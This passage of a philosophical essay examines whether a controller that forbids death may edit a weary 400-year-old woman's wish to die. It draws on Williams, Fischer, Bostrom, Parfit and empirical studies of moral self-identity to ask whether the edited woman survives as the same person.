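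The two standpoints also suggest a different attitude for a friend from the one Arneson recommended. Someone who had known Mara for a century and had listened to her explain why she was finished could be sorry for her about what happened that night and still be glad for her at breakfast. The friend wouldn't have to combine the two feelings into indifference.

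## Boredom, character and whether the same person survives

A friend who is sorry about what happened that night but glad for Mara at breakfast assumes that she is still the same person. If the edit replaced her with someone else, it did the original Mara no good, and the controller broke its own rule that nobody may die. Whether the edit replaced her depends on how much the controller had to change, which depends on why she had lost interest in living. She was 400, so boredom is the most obvious possibility.

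### The woman who lived too long

Bernard Williams's essay "The Makropulos Case" (1973) discusses Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. Her father, physician to a sixteenth-century emperor, tested an elixir of life on her. By the time of the play she is 342, 58 years younger than Mara is now, and indifferent to everything. Singing and silence are the same to her. She refuses another dose and dies, and a young woman destroys the recipe over the protests of some older men.

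Many desires are conditional on staying alive. Greene (2017), in *Value in Very Long Lives*, gives the example of a dental procedure, which you may want if you are going to live but wouldn't live in order to have. Categorical desires, such as wanting to finish a novel, give you a reason to stay alive. Williams thinks a person's character limits what can matter to her, and that by 342 Elina had been through everything that could make sense to a woman like her and had no categorical desires left. He attributes her boredom to this rather than to bad luck or a gloomy temperament, and thinks the same would happen to anyone who lived long enough.

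Someone might try to escape boredom by turning into a new sort of person every century or so. Williams sets two conditions for any such escape. The one who lives on must be me, and the life must be suitably related to the aims I now have in wanting to survive. A series of new characters might never be bored, but the later ones might not be me, or might care about nothing that I care about.

An overnight edit is a fast version of this escape. It meets the first condition if it is small enough. Whether it meets the second depends on what Mara still wants. If she would like to see a friend's orchard mature, the edited life can fulfil that desire. If she has no such desires, no future can meet the condition, because she has no aims for it to fulfil. The second condition is therefore a stronger objection to the edit the more Mara resembles Elina.

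Williams's requirement, like the preference-affecting view, would count against curing a depressed patient who had lost every interest, which suggests that it is too strict. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) similarly argues that toddlers have good reason to live to adulthood, although they will then pursue things that no toddler would consider. But Mara has a settled opinion about living another century, while a toddler has none about being an adult. The example shows that a life can be worth having because of desires one doesn't have yet, but not that someone else may install them.

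### Pleasures that come back

John Martin Fischer replied to Williams in 1994 that not all pleasures wear out. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove that she can has little reason to climb it again. But according to Against Professional Philosophy (2020), Fischer thinks the pleasures of good food, music, sex and prayer can recur for ever, as long as a person spaces them sensibly and doesn't repeat them mechanically. The philosopher Corliss Lamont had earlier offered himself as evidence, saying that he had been drinking water for sixty-two years and still loved it.

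Sixty-two years is a short test of a theory about eternity, but the point suggests that the controller could try changing a person's routine before editing their desires. Mara may have been listening to the same quartets every evening since her third century. If so, she needs a break from them and possibly some new friends.

Fischer's pleasures may not be enough. A passenger can enjoy the film on a long flight without wishing the flight were longer, and Mara might enjoy each breakfast but see no reason to arrange for more. Beglin's *Should I Choose to Never Die?* (2017) explains why better pleasures might not help. Boredom in Williams's sense is a fault in how a person relates to her surroundings. She can be surrounded by worthwhile things, and even agree that they are worthwhile, but be unable to care about them. If Mara is bored in this way, the controller is right that the trouble lies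 in her and not in her circumstances.

Chastain questions Williams's assumption that a life needs desire to be worth having. A woman sitting in the sun after a long illness may want nothing at all, but it would be odd to say that the afternoon is therefore worth nothing to her. If Chastain is right to doubt this assumption, Elina's lack of categorical desires didn't prove that her life was no longer worth having. The same doubt weakens the case for giving Mara a wish to live, because the controller could instead restore her ability to enjoy an afternoon and leave her wishes alone, though she might still want to die.

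### A life with no way out

Williams held that an eternal life would have to contain something that made boredom unthinkable. Burley (2009) reports Fischer's objection that we don't ask this of ordinary lives, which can be worth living despite some boredom. Beglin defends the requirement and argues that a mortal's boredom ends when she dies, but someone who gives up the ability to die and then becomes bored has to endure it for ever. A fair chance of avoiding that isn't enough, so she would want to be unable to take the possibility seriously.

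Most very long lives would not be like this. The longevity researcher Steven Austad calculated in 2010 that people immune to ageing and disease would live for 5,775 years on average before an accident killed them. Mara can't count even on an accident, because the controller would presumably prevent it. By ruling out death, the controller has made Williams's standard reasonable for her. It could then meet that standard literally, by making her incapable of boredom, but its own rule is what made boredom so serious a danger. If she were free to die, she could put up with some risk of boredom, as everyone else does.

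### Editing boredom itself

Greene is much more relaxed about making people unable to be bored. Doctors already treat anxiety and depression by acting on the brain, and nobody thinks that a patient stops existing when the medication works. Even if human minds left alone would drift into boredom over the centuries, a future doctor could prevent this if boredom also has a physical basis. To prove that a very long life must become boring, a critic would have to show that a person cannot persist over time without the brain states that make her bored. Greene finds no successful argument for this in Williams or anyone else. A tendency to tire of repetition might be part of someone's character, but it is hard to believe that she has to feel bored to remain herself.

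Greene also suggests forgetting as a gentler remedy. Repetition bores us only if we remember it, so a meal at a favourite restaurant can seem new to someone who has forgotten the last one. A memory like ours, fairly accurate about recent years and hazier further back, might keep an endless life fresh. Greene recommends keeping close repetitions at least a few hundred years apart. Perhaps Mara's only trouble is that she remembers too much. But she judged her life complete partly by looking back over it, so a controller that made her forget faster would remove her evidence for that judgment, and possibly her memories of some of the people she loved.

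In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a civilisation that has solved its practical problems and can reshape human nature as it likes. It could easily remove the feeling of boredom. As Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains, the remaining worry is that people would feel happy and full of purpose but be mistaken. A person's life might be objectively boring even if they never felt bored.

Bostrom responds to the worry about boredom by conceding that a few decades of study might exhaust what is interesting in Shakespeare, but he thinks the enjoyment of a cup of tea renews itself. The 162,330th cup, on your 200th birthday, may be as good as one you drank a century before. He also thinks a civilisation that had stopped developing needn't be monotonous, and compares it to a kaleidoscope, which keeps making new patterns under fixed rules.

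He also suggests, less reassuringly, that people who ran out of art could change their criteria of interestingness a little and appreciate finer differences. A connoisseur does something like this, and usually learns to hear or taste what was there all along. But if the criteria change whenever interesting things run low, there will always seem to be enough of them, so someone whose criteria the controller keeps adjusting will find her life interesting whatever is in it.

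A hedonist sees nothing wrong with living a boring life without noticing, while an objective-list theorist may see a great deal wrong with it. In a review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) notes that Bostrom never defends a way of weighing rich experiences against a lack of meaning, so Bostrom can't say whether the pleasures make up for that lack.

The same proposal has divided contributors to an internet forum. *Utopic Nightmares* suggests that a sufficiently advanced society could edit boredom out of people, or let them decide when to feel it. Boredom was useful while there were discoveries to make, and we already manage our emotions by avoiding people who make us miserable. If losing boredom made life less exciting, we could edit that too. (Glover complained that this sort of move disposes of any objection to anything.)

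One commenter called the idea abhorrent. The essay's author asked what the commenter would do if there were no exciting truths left to discover but a technology could supply the same thrill. The commenter said they would refuse it and would literally prefer death. They presumably had no wish to die, so a person can think some improvements are worse than death without being ill or weary of life.

*Against Against Boredom*, a reply to the essay, objects that eliminating boredom would serve people's feelings and not their well-being, because boredom makes them give up a comfortable position and accept a worse stretch on the way to something better. Someone in the discussion also remarked that you can spare people pain without removing their sensitivity to it, by building a world where nothing painful happens to them. You could likewise spare them boredom by filling a world with interesting things.

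### Regaining reasons or losing the ability to notice

How editing boredom affects Mara depends partly on what boredom did for her. Pain is a useful comparison. *Book review*, a forum post about Bostrom's book, mentions his example of people born unable to feel pain, who often have health problems as a result. Bostrom imagines giving them an invisible layer of sensors that would pull a hand off a hot plate without hurting, so they would have the protection of pain without the pain. Similarly, after a good edit of boredom, Mara would still drop a stale pursuit and look for a better one, but she wouldn't have to suffer first.

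A crude edit would also remove the protection. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) ranks boredom with sympathy and consciousness as the three human qualities whose loss would destroy most of the future's value. He stresses that boredom is selective. We want to get bored with replaying the same level of a video game, even if the pixels change shade, but not with breathing.

This selectiveness suggests a test, which is to give the edited Mara the same puzzle every morning for a year. If she puts it aside after a week and goes to see her friends, she can still tell a stale activity from a fresh one, and her interest in her friends probably depends on what they are like. If she solves it on the 365th morning with the same delight as on the first, her delight in being alive may be equally undiscriminating. The test needs a puzzle rather than a cup of tea because Bostrom is probably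 right that the pleasure of tea renews itself. An advantage of the test is that it doesn't rely on her opinion of the edit.

She could pass this test by ranking her occupations sensibly and still have lost the ability to conclude that even the best of them isn't worth staying alive for. One could check for this by describing to her a stranger who lives in hopeless misery and asking whether he has any reason to want his life to end. If she can't see one, the controller has probably damaged her ability to judge any life, including her own. If she can, the controller may have left that ability intact or disabled it only for her own life.

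Philosophers will also disagree about whether there is anything for her to miss. Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if it serves motives she already has or could reach from them by sound deliberation. On that view, giving Mara strong categorical desires gives her reasons to live as real as anyone's, so she can't be failing to notice that she lacks them. Someone who thinks that reasons come from what is worth caring about will say that her new desires could be strong even if their objects aren't worth much. Williams's theory of reasons therefore makes the edit look more like a cure, even though his other work made a long life look hopeless.

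### How much the controller has to change

Since Mara could reason her way back to a deleted wish, the controller also has to remove her judgment that her life is complete. But she spent twenty years on that judgment, and it rests on things like what she remembers doing, whom she has outlived and what she thinks a life is for. She may well reach it again if those remain, but to remove them the controller would have to change more and more of her mind. The result may be a contented person who is no longer Mara, in which case the controller would have ended the life it was meant to save.

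The size of the edit therefore depends on how good her reasons were. If her wish to die came from a disturbance of mood, little else may support it, and a small repair might be enough. A conclusion that fits everything she knows and values would take far more work to remove. The controller could avoid that work by damaging her reasoning so that she never reached the conclusion again, but few people would call that a small change.

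Whether any of this would end Mara's life depends on what makes someone the same person over time. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit builds his account from direct psychological connections, such as remembering an experience, acting on an earlier intention, and continuing to have a belief, a desire or a trait. Connectedness is strong if the number of connections over a day is at least half the number that hold over every day in the lives of nearly all actual people. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. On the theory of identity Parfit sets out, Mara survives the night if the chain continues and nobody else is continuous with her in the same way.

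Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Mara has 1,000 memories, beliefs, desires and traits this evening, and that an ordinary night would preserve 990 of them. She then needs to keep half that number, 495.

| What the controller removes | Lost beyond an ordinary night | Kept | Does the wish return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wish to die | 1 | 989 | Probably, since she still thinks her life is complete |
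| The wish and the judgment | 2 | 988 | Quite possibly, since its grounds remain |
| The wish, the judgment and its grounds | 150 | 840 | Probably not |
| Most of her memories, values and traits | 600 | 390 | No, but the chain has broken |

Changing one desire, or even 150, is far too little to stop Mara from being the same person. The controller therefore has a wide range of edits that are large enough to last but small enough for her to survive. Arneson's pill, which replaces most of what a man cares about, would come closer to the upper limit. Nobody can really count the contents of a mind, and Parfit would give more weight to features that distinguish a person from other people. Mara's view of her own life might be one of those features, but it would have to outweigh hundreds of others for its loss to make her a different person.

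The controller can change far more by working slowly. If Mara loses 5% of her remaining original features every night, the overlap from one night to the next stays well above the threshold, so the chain holds. After a hundred nights she has only about six of the original thousand. Parfit thinks connectedness matters more than continuity, so he could say that she has survived but that little of what matters in survival is left. Ordinary life does this too, but more slowly. Mara at 400 may have very little in common with Mara at 20, yet nobody treated the change as a death.

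Parfit doubts that we should look for the exact point at which a person would be gone. Adapting a case from Williams, he imagines a surgeon with a row of switches, each of which replaces a little of your mind with a little of Napoleon's. It is hard to believe that any one switch kills you. He thinks that in the middle of the row, we could have no answer to whether the person was you, without missing any fact about what had happened. For Mara, we would then ask how much of her the edit preserved. An edit that removes a great deal can be a serious loss, somewhat like a partial death, without ending her existence.

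Williams used a similar story to suggest the opposite view. In "The Self and the Future" (1970), someone tells you that you will be tortured tomorrow. They then add that you will first lose your memories and acquire another person's. Most people find that this doesn't make them less afraid, which suggests that they still expect to be the one in pain. If survival follows the body or the brain, Mara survives even the largest edit in the table. But the controller has still failed Williams's other condition, because almost nothing in the life she wakes up to relates to the aims she had before.

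People also value some of their features more than others. Parfit describes a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who intends to give the peasants the vast estates he will inherit. Afraid that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke, and she promises not to revoke it. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think that he has ceased to exist. When he asks her in middle age to revoke the document, she may feel that the man she made her promise to no longer exists and so cannot release her from it.

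Mara could make a similar declaration about her view that her life is finished. Her saying so wouldn't make the edited woman a different person, any more than the Russian actually dies when he turns conservative. But it would give her friends a reason to treat the loss of that view as much larger than the loss of one item out of a thousand. She could instead have said that the wish was a nuisance and no part of who she was.

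If the edit is so large that it ends Mara's life, then in a way she has got what she wanted. The woman who thanks the controller in the morning is a new person, so her thanks can't count as Mara's approval. The controller can excuse the edit by saying of her what Petersen says of people built to love laundry, that she would never have existed otherwise. But this excuse requires the controller to admit that Mara is dead.

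### What people think destroys a person

In *The Essential Moral Self* (2014), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols used five experiments to find out which mental changes ordinary people think matter most to identity. In one, participants read about a man who had lost part of his mind after brain surgery, such as his memories, his desires, his ability to recognise objects or his moral conscience. They then said how far he was still the same person. In another, participants said which traits would go with someone's soul if it moved into a new body. Moral traits mattered more than any other part of the mind. Memories, especially emotional and autobiographical ones, mattered a fair amount, and basic perception mattered least.

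For *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), the same researchers then questioned 248 people who had a family member with one of three diseases: frontotemporal dementia, which often damages social and moral behaviour; Alzheimer's disease, which is best known for destroying memory; or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly affects movement. Participants reported the patient's symptoms and how far the patient still seemed to be the same person. Frontotemporal dementia disrupted identity most and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis least. In statistical models, moral change was the main predictor of this disruption, while depression and memory loss had no measurable effect.

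If Mara's friends judge in the same way, they will say she is still Mara as long as she is as honest and kind as before. They might say so even if the controller had removed enough of her memories to break Parfit's chain. They might also say she was gone if the controller had made her cruel and changed nothing else. The experiments show what people think about identity, not what is true, and the psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom have argued that they don't even show what people think. People say "he's not the same person" about someone who has changed a lot, without believing that anybody has died. A wife who says it about her husband still visits him and considers herself married to him.

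The direction of a change also affects these judgments. In *Personal Identity and the Phineas Gage Effect* (2015), Kevin Tobia told some people about a kind man who became cruel after an accident, and others about a cruel man who became kind. The two changes differed only in direction, but people were more inclined to say the man was no longer the same person when he had become cruel than when he had become kind.

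George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe offer an explanation in *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), which reports three studies. In the first, participants were more likely to see a person's true self in behaviour they thought morally good than in behaviour they thought bad. The second included changes that liberals and conservatives value differently, such as becoming more patriotic or giving up money for social justice, and each side tended to see the true self in the changes it approved of. In the third, participants judged a man whose beliefs and feelings about homosexuality conflicted. Their answers about his true self depended on their own values, not on whether a belief or a feeling was involved.

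Wanting to live isn't exactly a moral virtue, so these results may not carry over to Mara. If they do, most onlookers will think her new wish expresses the real Mara and the old one was foreign to her. They will say she is herself again, as families do when a depression lifts. Families are often right about that, because they remember the person before the illness. But Mara's friends would be inclined to say it whether or not she had been ill, because they are glad she wants to live. Someone who holds the view Linden calls sour grapes, that death is a fitting end to a full life, might think the wish the controller removed was the one that expressed the real Mara.

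The onlookers' feeling that Mara has come back to herself can't independently support the claim that the edit was a cure. If the feeling comes from their belief that living is better for her, treating it as further evidence counts that belief twice. It could also lead them to underestimate the size of the edit, since a large change for the better may look to them like no change at all.

One way to test the onlookers' judgment is to ask them about the rival controller, which removed Mara's last hesitations about dying. In this test, its edit is exactly as large as the first controller's, and Mara wakes just as grateful. If the onlookers say that one controller restored her and the other destroyed her, they are probably judging by what each one made her want.
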